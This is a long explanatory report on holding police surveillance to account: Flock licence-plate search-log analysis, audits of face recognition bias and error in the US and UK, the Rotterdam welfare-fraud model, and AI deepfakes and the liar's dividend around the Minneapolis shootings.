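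The campaign made the cameras a public issue before either draft appeared, but it is unclear how much the map contributed to the withdrawals. Global Voices' *The future of mass surveillance in Serbia* (2023) reports that both drafts would also have given police officers more authority and strengthened political influence over the force. Critics objected to those provisions too.

The withdrawals denied the government a legal basis for biometric surveillance but did not stop it from installing cameras. Serbia's network has since grown to 8,000 cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Serbia’s surveillance systems are rising amid a democratic deficit*. The government planned to adopt a new law on police data by the end of June 2026. The Belgrade Centre for Security Policy, or BCBP (2026), objected that the draft left important terms undefined. In July the justice ministry published a separate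 data protection bill that would ban mass, indiscriminate biometric identification through video surveillance. The bill covers police data processing in its own section, where the general rules apply only secondarily, according to Captain Compliance's *Serbia’s Draft Personal Data Protection Law*. The ban may therefore not bind the police.

### Maps of Brazil and the United States

O Panóptico, a Brazilian monitoring project, counts face recognition projects instead of individual cameras. By 4 April 2026 it had documented 535 projects in public spaces, potentially monitoring more than 97 million people, according to CIVICUS's *AI-Enabled Human Rights Threats to Civil Society*. Brazil's data protection law does not cover processing for public safety, and a law professor quoted in the same report says that cities sign contracts for these systems without consulting the public. A national inventory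 shows how far the technology has spread, but not how many faces each system scans or how often it is wrong.

In the United States, DeFlock maps licence-plate readers, including those from Flock Safety, the largest supplier in this dispute. Volunteers add each camera to OpenStreetMap, a free map that anyone can edit. Flock's lawyers sent the site's founder, Will Freeman, a cease-and-desist letter in early 2025, but he kept the site running. DeFlock's map shows drivers which roads have cameras, but they need the search logs to find out who searches the records and why.

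### How one town's log covers the country

Flock's cameras photograph every passing car. AI reads the plate and identifies features such as dents, roof racks and bumper stickers, and the system stores the result with the time and place. Police can search the records without a warrant, but the system prompts them to enter a reason.

Many agencies share their cameras with others across the country, so one search can cover the networks of thousands of agencies and organisations. Each agency can download a "network audit", a log of others' searches of its cameras. A request to one small police department can therefore reveal searches by departments across the country. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* explains that anonymous researchers requested this log from the police in Danville, Illinois, and gave the results to reporters.

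Analysts then have to clean the data. A search of 5,000 networks can appear in 5,000 separate logs, so anyone who combines ten agencies' logs without removing duplicates may count it ten times. Next they classify the reasons given for the searches, usually a few words that an officer typed. A simple text search for "ice" would also find "police" and "office". They also have to know that "ATL" in a reason from Tempe, Arizona, is police code for "attempt to locate", not Atlanta.

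Finally, analysts compare the search with the law or the agency's policy and ask the agency to explain it. Police in Davidson, North Carolina, logged a search as "Employment Background". When the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked about it, the police chief said the entry was poorly worded. He said a background check had turned up a possible violation of a protective order, and the search concerned that violation.

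A spreadsheet or a short program can do most of this work. A language model could help sort misspelt or unusual reasons, but a person should still read the entries before accusing an agency of wrongdoing.

Logs from a few agencies are much better at catching broad searches than narrow ones. If there are N networks, a search covers m of them, and analysts obtain logs from k agencies chosen at random, the chance that at least one log includes the search is roughly:

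P(found) = 1 − (1 − m/N)^k

The table applies this to three searches that EFF found, assuming 6,500 networks in total.

| Search | Networks searched | Chance of finding it with one log | With ten logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spokane County, Washington: "no kings" | 95 | 1.5% | 14% |
| Beaumont, Texas: "KINGS DAY PROTEST" | 1,774 | 27% | 96% |
| Lubbock, Texas: "protest veh" | 5,966 | 92% | Over 99.9% |

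An officer who searches only local cameras will therefore probably go unnoticed unless someone requests the logs of that officer's agency or a neighbouring one.

### What the Flock logs contained

The Danville data included more than 4,000 searches that state and local police ran for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus. ICE had no contract with Flock at the time, so local officers were giving it access informally. The Barbed Wire's *Texas Police Are Running Constitutionally Questionable AI License Plate Searches for ICE* describes an independent review of the same data.

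Some federal agencies also had direct access. Logs from three police departments showed that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras, according to 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*. One of the departments said it had not known it was sharing data with CBP. School districts may also have been unaware that they were sharing data. Piedmont Exedra's *ICE taps into school security cameras to aid Trump's immigration crackdown* (2026) reports that out-of-state police searched the districts' cameras far more often than the districts did.

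In the best-known entry, from May 2025, an officer at a Texas sheriff's office who was looking for a woman gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". The search covered about 83,000 cameras, including some in states where abortion is legal. The sheriff's office denied that it was investigating her over an abortion, and Flock called the reporting "clickbait". Truthout's *Resistance to Flock Cameras and Police Surveillance Is Exploding* reports that documents other than the log later showed the office had targeted her for ending her own pregnancy, on behalf of an allegedly abusive former partner who tried to press charges.

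EFF collected a much larger set of search logs through public records requests, covering more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies from December 2024 to October 2025. More than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests, often giving only the word "protest" as the reason. More than 80 agencies had used derogatory or stereotyping language about Romani people, often without mentioning a suspected crime, according to an EFF analysis republished by Techdirt.

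A later EFF analysis looked at police searches over minor matters. Officers at 26 agencies had used the network for noise complaints. School police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026, over half of their total, to check whether pupils lived in the district. The district defended the practice as a way to catch residency fraud. EFF considers the checks a serious invasion of privacy because a search can reveal where a family worships or sees a doctor, but did not identify a law that they broke.

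A search log can embarrass an agency, but a regulator has little to enforce unless the searches violate a rule, such as the one Illinois had.

### What followed

Illinois law bars police from sharing plate data for investigations into abortion or immigration status. In June 2025 the state's secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, asked the attorney general to investigate after learning that the Texas search had reached cameras in Mount Prospect, a Chicago suburb. In August Giannoulias's office found in an audit that Flock had given CBP access to Illinois data, and he ordered the company to shut it off. Flock told 404 Media that it had "paused all federal pilots".

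Sharing license plate data with agencies in other states is illegal in California, but 404 Media's *California Cops Investigate ‘Immigration Protest’ With AI-Camera System* reports that logs showed police doing it. A state can enforce such a law only if somebody checks the logs, as reporters did in this case.

Flock also said it would require officers to select a specific crime when they search, which makes logs easier to sort but does not prevent sharing. 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* reports that in January 2026 the state's wildlife agency was still searching more than 5,000 networks for reasons such as "Immigration (civil/administrative) - I.C.E." Senator Ron Wyden concluded that Flock was not interested in fixing the potential for abuse and that local officials could best protect residents by removing the cameras, according to 404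 Media's *ICE, Secret Service, Navy All Had Access to Flock's Nationwide Network*.

DeFlock counted at least 68 cities that had cancelled Flock contracts by May 2026. That is little more than 1% of the 5,000 or more communities where the company operated a year earlier. Some cities only changed supplier. Asheville, North Carolina, approved a contract with Flock's competitor Axon as part of a new police surveillance centre.

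Flock's largest recent loss was San Diego, whose council voted unanimously on 16 November 2026 to end its contract. Several members had changed their minds around the time it emerged that an officer may have used the cameras to track a domestic violence victim, according to an NBC report summarised in PANA's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). Hindmon and Rusch (2026), in *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*, also cite growing concern about privacy. Log analysis contributed to that concern nationally, but the local officer's suspected misuse of the cameras may have mattered more to the vote.

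Other changes were smaller. After EFF asked about school residency searches, police in Delhi Township, Ohio, said they would document them differently. That will make the searches easier to audit, but the department did not promise to stop them.

### What the logs miss

About 20% of the searches that EFF reviewed, some 2.4 million, had a vague reason such as "investigation" or "suspect". If one in a thousand of these concerned a protest, a keyword analysis would miss 2,400 protest searches. Officers who know that outsiders read the logs also have an incentive to be vague, so publicity may make the next analysis less informative. Making officers choose from a menu of crimes does not solve this, because they can select a false reason as easily as type one.

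The name in a log can also be misleading. According to EFF, local agencies have lent their logins to federal immigration officers, whose searches then appear under the local agency's name.

Stalking is especially hard to spot, because an officer looking for a former partner is unlikely to enter that as the reason. Truthout reports that at least 16 officers lost their jobs over such searches, and that most of the cases came to light because victims reported them. It cites the Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing over the cameras. Internal investigations uncovered only a few of the cases, though departments could have looked for officers who repeatedly searched for the same plate.

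Outsiders can look for that pattern only if the log includes the plates. Some departments released unredacted logs, and a site called HaveIBeenFlocked made more than 2.3 million plates searchable so drivers could check whether police had searched for theirs. Flock threatened the site and restricted the information available through records requests.

The ACLU and EFF, which usually side with critics of surveillance, favour laws that would keep such details private. In *Who Watches the Watchers?*, van Pelt, the site's author, replies that unredacted logs are the only check that works, and says they led directly to criminal charges against a Milwaukee officer. But publishing a plate also reveals that police were interested in its owner, who may be a victim or a witness. An agency could replace each plate with a random code that stays the same throughout the log. Analysts could then spot repeated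 searches for a car without learning whose it was, though drivers would need another way to check their own plates.

### The case for the cameras

Flock denies that its network is mass surveillance and points out that it deletes most data on a schedule. Police say the cameras help solve serious crimes. For example, after a gunman killed two students at Brown University in December 2025, a witness described a car, and police used Flock's cameras to help trace it to the suspect. Some searches that mention protests were meant to protect the protesters. Police in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 searches after a tip that someone planned to cause harm at protests.

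It is much harder to say how often the cameras help. Flock claimed in 2024 that its technology helped solve 10% of reported crime in the United States, but an academic who had overseen the study behind the figure later expressed doubts about its data. Search logs record that a search took place but not whether it led to an arrest. If departments linked each search to the outcome of its case, outsiders could compare how often searches involving stolen cars, missing people and noise complaints were useful. Delhi Township did not say how many of its residency investigations were justified.

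### New Orleans's private cameras

Log analysis also depends on a public agency holding the log. In New Orleans, the nonprofit Project NOLA ran a network of 200 face recognition cameras that residents and businesses had installed on private property. When the system detected someone on a wanted list, it sent the person's location to an app on police officers' phones. Police used these alerts in dozens of arrests from 2023, according to The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move*, which draws on Washington Post reporting.

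The city's 2022 rules for face recognition limited police to searches for specific violent crimes and required trained examiners at a state facility to oversee the results. But the city wrote them assuming that police would do the searching. The city's chief public defender, Danny Engelberg, said that using a private body removed both the safeguards and the tools that defence lawyers need to hold people accountable.

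Public records law has a similar gap because it generally covers only government agencies. A resident could ask the police for emails, arrest reports and any alerts they had kept, but the nonprofit controlled the other records, including the wanted list and any record of false alerts. Without those, outsiders cannot work out how often the system sent officers after the wrong person.

Supporters say the network contributed to a marked fall in crime, and police used it after the New Year's attack of 2025 and a jail escape that May. The department said it would suspend the alerts shortly before the Post published its investigation. The Post's reporters had examined arrest reports and found that police left face recognition out of most of them. They also found that police had left these cases out of the department's required reports to the city council.

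## Testing police face recognition from outside

Arrest reports and search logs can show that police used face recognition, but seldom how often it was wrong. How much outsiders can learn about its errors depends on their access. If they can run the software on photographs of people whose identities they know, they can measure its error rate for each demographic group. If they can only watch police use it, they can count how many of its matches are right, but not how many wanted people it missed. Otherwise, they depend on documents, leaks and the cases of people whom police wrongly accused, which can prove that errors happen but not how common they are.

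### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. They did not need the developers' permission, because the companies sold their software as online services. Existing collections of test photographs contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so they built a new benchmark from 1,270 portraits of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They labelled each portrait by sex and by skin type, using a six-point scale from dermatology for skin type, and counted each product's errors.

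The products got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong between 20.8% and 34.7% of the time, compared with no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, points out that the gaps were smaller when the researchers looked at sex or skin type alone. The review traces many later audits to this one. These percentages are not error rates for police searches, because guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them.

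In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test to find out whether publicity had made the companies improve. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named.

| Company | Named in the first study | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
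| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies improved within about a year, and all three then did better than the two newcomers, Amazon and Kairos. That suggests public naming works, but the newcomers had no earlier scores, so there was no way to compare their rate of improvement with that of the named companies.

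The improvement was also mostly limited to what the auditors had measured. *Saving Face* (2020) tested commercial products on a new set of celebrity photographs. Companies that had already faced an audit still had smaller gaps in guessing people's sex, so they had not merely tuned their software to the parliamentary portraits. But when Microsoft's and Amazon's products guessed people's ages, the error rates for darker-skinned women were about 29 percentage points higher than those for the best-scoring group.

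### What NIST's tests show now

NIST, the US standards institute, tests identification algorithms that developers submit. Its 2019 study found that most algorithms performed differently across demographic groups. False matches were often 10 to 100 times more common in some groups than in others. But a few highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap in false matches, according to the study's summary, which Explore AI Ethics (2019) reproduces.

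Accuracy has improved greatly since then. Grother, who leads the tests, described "broad durable gains" in 2026 and warned that agencies might keep using old algorithms. One leading developer's latest entry made over 40% fewer errors on border photographs than its 2025 entry.

Demographic gaps now vary widely between products. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compares photographs of different people who share a sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold so that about three in 100,000 comparisons produce a false match overall, then reports how much higher the rate is in the worst group than in the best. Missed matches often result from poor lighting or camera placement, which an agency can fix. False match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, often because the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from some groups.

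An outsider can look up a police force's algorithm in these results only if the force discloses which version it uses. Even then, the results do not show how the algorithm performs with the force's own threshold, photographs and gallery.

### Counting alerts on London's streets

Live face recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist, and alerts officers when it finds a match. London's Metropolitan Police tried it ten times between 2016 and 2019. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, of the University of Essex, watched the last six trials from the control rooms and reviewed the force's documents. In their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019), they followed 42 alerts from the software's match to the outcome.

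| What happened after the alert | Number |
|---|---|
| Officers in the control room or on the street rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers believed the match but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person and found the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person and found the match was right | 8 |
| Total | 42 |

Only eight of the 42 matches were verifiably correct, a precision of 19%. The real figure may be higher, because nobody checked the identities of 20 people. If the officers were right to reject 16 matches and all four people lost in the crowd were on the watchlist, precision would be 29%. If all 20 unchecked matches were correct, it would be 67%.

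The officers' judgement was unreliable too. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were the wrong person, even though an officer had judged each match credible. Police forces often present this human check as the main protection against the software's mistakes.

The Metropolitan Police said its error rate was only about one in 1,000. It had divided the false alerts by the number of faces scanned, which includes thousands of people whom the software never matched to anybody. The two figures can describe the same operation. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera, ten of them are on the watchlist, and the software finds eight of the ten and wrongly flags 34 other people:

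false alerts as a share of faces = 34 ÷ 100,000 = 0.034%

precision = 8 ÷ (8 + 34) = 19%

If 100 people in the same crowd were on the watchlist and the software found 80 of them, precision would rise to 70% with no change in the false alert rate. Precision depends partly on how many people on the watchlist walk past. The false alert rate measures how likely the software is to flag a passer-by by mistake, while precision measures how far an officer can trust an alert.

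A British Transport Police trial shows that the false alert rate can reveal little about whether face recognition is useful. By June 2026 the force had scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports that the total later passed 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests directly from face recognition, at a cost of £320,000. One false match in 500,000 faces is a rate of 0.0002%, which looks excellent on its own.

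The Metropolitan Police's recent results are much better than those of its early trials by either measure. Its October 2025 annual report listed ten false alerts from more than three million faces, or 0.0003%, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Officers dismissed four of the ten before approaching anyone, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. In 2026, the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reported 12 false alerts for the previous year and more than 2,100 arrests from the technology in total. If the cameras produced even 500 correct alerts in a year with 12 false ones, precision would be almost 98%.

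These are the force's own counts, and no independent observer has followed the alerts as Fussey and Murray did. The small number of errors also makes bias hard to measure. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, which the force called statistically insignificant. If 40% of the people scanned were Black and errors fell on everyone equally, at least eight of ten would involve Black people only about 1% of the time. At 50%, it would happen about 5% of the time. Whether the result is significant therefore depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. Outsiders cannot count them for the force's pilot in the London district of Croydon, because it deleted the images of people who matched nobody on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The imbalance could also come from the makeup of the watchlist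 instead of the algorithm.

Sussex Police reported that it scanned 180,000 faces and that all 61 resulting alerts were correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. With so few alerts, the true share of wrong alerts could still be as high as about 5%.

### The bias in Britain's police database

Police across the UK also search the Police National Database for faces from security cameras, phones and doorbells. They make around 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the *Summary* (2025) by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) to test the search software for bias and published the results on 4 December 2025.

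The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and mixed their pictures with about 180,000 custody images, balanced by sex and ethnicity. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers in the gallery and 3,914 for volunteers who were not. With no threshold, the correct person came first in 99.9% of searches for volunteers in the gallery. The table, from NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), shows the results at different thresholds. A false result is a search that returns a candidate when the person is not in the gallery.

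| Threshold | Correct person returned | False results, everyone | False results, white women | False results, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

The same software can therefore look fair or badly biased depending on its threshold, and the police will not disclose the one they use. But the Home Office says the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at that threshold, and in the laboratory's results it did so only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower. At 0.8, false results were already far more common for Black people (5.5%) and Asian people (4.0%) than for white people (0.04%).

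Documents obtained by journalists show that the police had known this for over a year. A minister told Parliament that the Home Office received draft findings in March 2024, in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias that September and raised the threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained of losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month after making it.

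If most of the lost matches were correct, that fall is hard to reconcile with the laboratory test, in which even a threshold of 0.9 kept over nine in ten of the correct matches. Either police search with much worse photographs than the volunteers' well-lit pictures, or many of the earlier matches were wrong. Nobody has published the records needed to check. The real gallery is also about 100 times the size of the test gallery, which would usually produce more false matches at the same threshold.

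A false result puts people in the custody database at risk, because police may start to treat them as suspects. Their risk also depends on whom police search for. With an even mix of search photographs and a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked wrong candidates. When the laboratory adjusted the mix to match arrests, their share fell to 9%.

The Home Office said that trained officers review every match, and it asked the police inspectorate to examine the system. It had also bought a replacement algorithm, which the police planned to test in early 2026. The system ran version 5.5 of its software when the developer was already selling 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had learned of the bias only the week before publication. It said in its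 *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed nobody had told it sooner.

### How wrongful arrests came to light

In the United States, much of the evidence about errors in police use of face recognition comes from people arrested by mistake. Police arrested Robert Williams of Detroit in January 2020 over stolen watches, and he learned only during questioning that face recognition software was involved. When he held the security camera picture next to his face, a detective said the computer must have got it wrong. The ACLU took up his case, and The New York Times reported it that June.

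Police concealed their use of the software in other records. Officers in Georgia arrested Randal Reid in 2022 over handbag thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. The arrest warrant relied on a "credible source". His lawyers sent the police photographs and video of him that showed he was not the thief, and reporters used public records to find the department's contract with a face recognition company. In 2024 The Washington Post examined records of more than 1,000 investigations that had used face recognition and found that police routinely failed to tell defendants about it. In some reports, officers wrote only that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means".

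Ordinary evidence usually exposes a mistaken face recognition match. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking, and surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Alain Vizcay Osorio, arrested in Kentucky in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque, showed that he had not been at the bank. A judge let his lawsuit proceed in November 2026, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

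US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, 50, at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was looking after four children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Police had accused her of bank thefts in North Dakota. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that she spent six months in detention and is suing for $10 million. Her lawyer used her bank records to show that she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. The police could have looked for such records before her arrest.

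The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests by March 2026, while CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) put the number at over a dozen that June. These are minimum figures because they leave out anyone who never learned that software had picked them and anyone who pleaded guilty to avoid a trial. We also can't calculate an error rate from them without knowing the number of searches.

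### The immigration app

Even less is known about the accuracy of ICE's Mobile Fortify app. The public first learned of the app from leaked emails, which 404 Media reported in *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*. Journalists also obtained the best evidence of its errors, a CBP official's testimony about a 2025 raid in Oregon. Agents used the app on a detained woman, and it returned two different wrong names, according to 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*.

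ICE had told lawmakers that the app's result was "definitive" and should count for more than a birth certificate. One woman's case is enough to refute that, but it doesn't show how often the app fails. It does suggest a simple check, because if two scans of the same face produce two names, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody knows who the person is. An inspector with the app's records could look for such contradictions across thousands of scans. Outsiders can't do this because they can't see the department's records or run the app themselves.

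### Obtaining the model in Rotterdam

Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch investigative newsroom, had much better access when it examined software that Rotterdam used to look for welfare fraud. The city scored about 30,000 benefit recipients a year and investigated many of those with the highest scores. Lighthouse requested the software under freedom of information law, and after long negotiations the city handed over the model itself. The city also accidentally disclosed the model's training data, which covered 12,707 past investigations.

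*Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), which Lighthouse published with WIRED, describes how the reporters ran the model on their own computers, gave it realistic profiles and varied one characteristic at a time to see how the score changed. The model used 315 pieces of information, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' opinions of people. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. The reporters found the model was only slightly better than chance at picking out people who had broken the rules.

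Watching caseworkers could not have produced these findings, because real recipients differ in many ways at once. Another problem, visible in the training data, was that the model had learned from the city's past choices about whom to investigate. But the reporting did not end the model's use, because Rotterdam had already stopped using it in 2021, after the city's own auditors criticized it.

Obtaining a police face recognition model would reveal less. Outsiders could test it on their own photographs, but they would also need the force's threshold and gallery, and publishing millions of custody photographs would harm the people in them. Britain's laboratory test avoided that harm by letting an expert body use custody images under supervision. But the Home Office controlled publication, and the public waited about 21 months after the draft findings. A contract could give the tester the right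 to publish by a fixed date.

### Whether audits help surveillance

An audit that finds bias shows the developer what to fix, which may let police use the software more widely and with less opposition. In London, for example, the Metropolitan Police said that a 2023 test by the National Physical Laboratory gave it the confidence to resume live face recognition after a pause, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. The test had found no statistically significant gap between groups at the force's threshold of 0.6, as ID Tech reported, although a significant imbalance against Black people appeared at slightly lower thresholds. Police could still use a perfectly accurate camera to identify everyone at a protest, and *Saving Face* notes that some uses of face analysis can cause harm even when the answer is correct.

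However, refusing to audit these systems would not have stopped police from using them. British police had been searching the national database with face recognition for a decade before the public learned that it was biased, and the errors mostly affected women and Black and Asian people. They benefit from a better algorithm or a higher threshold even if the surveillance continues.

An audit can look at more than accuracy. Fussey and Murray examined the watchlists, the legal basis for the trials and whether people could refuse to take part. Sometimes the software flagged people over a serious offence the courts had already dealt with, and officers arrested them for a lesser one. Fussey and Murray concluded that a court might well find the trials unlawful, and a more accurate algorithm would not change that. An audit of accuracy alone makes it easier for police to claim approval for the whole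 system, so auditors should also report what the system is for, whom it scans and what it achieves.

Critics can use such results, but police forces may ignore them. London expanded live face recognition in September 2026 even though the rail trial had led to no arrests.

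## Deepfakes and the value of video as evidence

Bystander video can lead to accountability only if a court, an editor or the public believes it is genuine, and AI has made people less willing to believe it. A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording that AI has made or altered to appear real, and anyone can now make one cheaply. People also use AI to sharpen genuine footage, which can add details the camera did not record. Once everyone knows that fakes are common, a person caught on camera can claim that a genuine recording is fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit of this the liar's dividend.

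### Invented scenes

After an ICE agent killed Renee Good in Minneapolis on 7 January 2026, fake images of her spread. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti's killing is the latest altered photo* (2026) describes a fake video of her car with stickers that appeared to say "Antifa Super Soldier" and "I like my ICE crushed". An AFP report carried by SpaceDaily describes a fake picture of her on the road with a masked agent's knee on her neck, as in the killing of George Floyd. The two fakes suited people with opposing views of the shooting, those who thought Good was a dangerous extremist and those who thought the agents were murderers.

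Neither fake changed what the genuine videos showed, but both took up the time of people trying to verify footage. DW's *Are ICE fakes trying to drown out real videos?* (2026) found that fake clips of immigration raids were drowning out evidence of fatal encounters. The digital forensics expert Hany Farid told The Minnesota Star Tribune that propagandists can succeed without anyone believing their lies if they "muddy the waters".

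Viewers often judge a recording by who shared it and whether it fits their politics. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined replies to an AI-generated recording in which Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order an attack on civilians. Most people distrusted the posts, but only 10.3% of comments mentioned AI. Many objected to the story that came with the recording, and some accepted the recording while rejecting the story. People who reject a fake for such reasons would probably reject a genuine recording just as readily if it accused their own side.

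### Genuine footage that AI has "enhanced"

Border Patrol officers killed Alex Pretti on 24 January, and bystanders' videos of the shooting were grainy. Someone used an AI tool to sharpen a frame of genuine video, and within a day the much clearer picture was spreading on social media. It showed agents around a kneeling man, one of them pointing a gun at his head, but the tool had left one agent without a head.

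The less obvious error was in Pretti's right hand, where the tool turned his phone into a blurred object that could pass for a gun. Roley reports in *AI-enhanced image depicting shooting of Minnesota nurse includes hallucinations* that some people shared the picture to condemn the agents and others to claim that Pretti had drawn a weapon. The picture therefore falsely supported the government's account, which the original footage contradicted. The New York Times reports in *ICE shootings have exposed how AI is deepening America's political crisis* that a Democratic senator later displayed an altered image of the shooting on the Senate floor.

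Other attempts went wrong in similar ways. People tried to match a government photograph of Pretti's gun to the blurry footage, and their tools produced sharp pictures of a different weapon, according to CP24's *Here's how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings*. One video seemed to show the gun going off by accident as an agent carried it away, which might have explained why other agents opened fire. Its maker had labelled it "AI enhanced", but Lead Stories' *Video Of Alex Pretti's Gun Misfiring In ICE Agent's Hand* (2026) found that the muzzle flash, smoke and sparks were not in the original footage.

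Like the tools that reconstruct masked faces, AI enhancement tools fill in missing detail with whatever is likely given their training pictures. Brightening a frame or enlarging it by ordinary means does not invent detail in this way, and readers can check the result if the newsroom also publishes the untouched frame. A court would never admit the enhanced picture of Pretti as evidence, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune. On social media, however, anyone who pointed out that it was altered risked seeming to defend the agents.

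### The White House photograph

Officials also publish altered images. On 22 January, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest that disrupted a service at a St Paul church where an ICE official is a pastor. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong looks calm. About half an hour later, the White House posted a version altered to show her sobbing, according to The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026). When reporters asked about the image, the White House referred them to a spokesman's post that said "The memes will continue."

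The activist's husband had filmed the arrest. Brook and Raza (2026) report in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* that she never appears to cry in more than seven minutes of video. An agent was also filming. When she asked him not to, he told her the recording was "not going to be on Twitter". Anyone could compare the husband's video and Noem's own post with the White House version, which made the alteration easy to prove.

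Software was less help. Google's image tools add an invisible watermark called SynthID, which a Google program can detect. When The Intercept tested the crying image, the program first indicated that Google's AI had altered it, but a later test indicated that it was authentic. Google could not explain the discrepancy. *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* (Briceño, 2026) reports that PolitiFact had found the watermark in the enhanced picture of Pretti. But a missing SynthID watermark is weak evidence that an image is authentic, because a forger can use another company's tool.

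### Genuine footage dismissed as fake

A documentary team had filmed Pretti in a tense confrontation with immigration agents on 13 January, 11 days before his death. When the team released the video, some people dismissed it as AI-generated, although it was genuine. *"That's AI" (It Isn't)* says they thought they were fighting misinformation. Chatbots can make the problem worse. NBC News reported that X's chatbot, Grok, said genuine footage from Minneapolis was made with AI.

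Sincere viewers and a faulty chatbot spread the doubt without anyone having to lie. Officials may not need to call footage fake to dismiss it, either. Donald Trump, for example, repeated his own account of Good's death after an aide had played one of the videos. Insisting on another interpretation, unlike calling a video fake, doesn't invite experts to test the footage.

### Experiments on false denials

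In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) used five online survey experiments with 15,287 American adults to test whether false denials work. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Of the participants, 11,820 read about it and 3,467 watched a video.

In most of the experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned participants to see either no response from the politician or one of two false denials. In the first, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more. In the second, the politician blamed political opponents for spreading lies. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

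Both denials raised support for the politician when the report was written, by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations in the two experiments that used both text and video. In the first of these, 44% of people who saw no response to the written report said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial. Claiming that the report was misinformation also won more support than apologising.

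The denials mostly failed against video. In the first experiment, in February 2021, neither blaming opponents nor appealing to general uncertainty had a significant effect. When the experiment was repeated exactly in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, while appealing to uncertainty still had no significant effect. The paper suggests that the result may have changed because the recent midterm elections had made people more partisan, or because more people knew about deepfakes. The share who had never heard of them had fallen from 22% to 8%.

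The reassuring result may no longer hold, because the public could not yet make a convincing video by typing a description when Schiff and colleagues collected their data. OpenAI first showed its video generator Sora in February 2024, and in May 2025 Google released one that added matching speech and sound. Many viewers have since made such videos on their own phones, so the claim that a video is fake may sound less far-fetched than it did in 2021.

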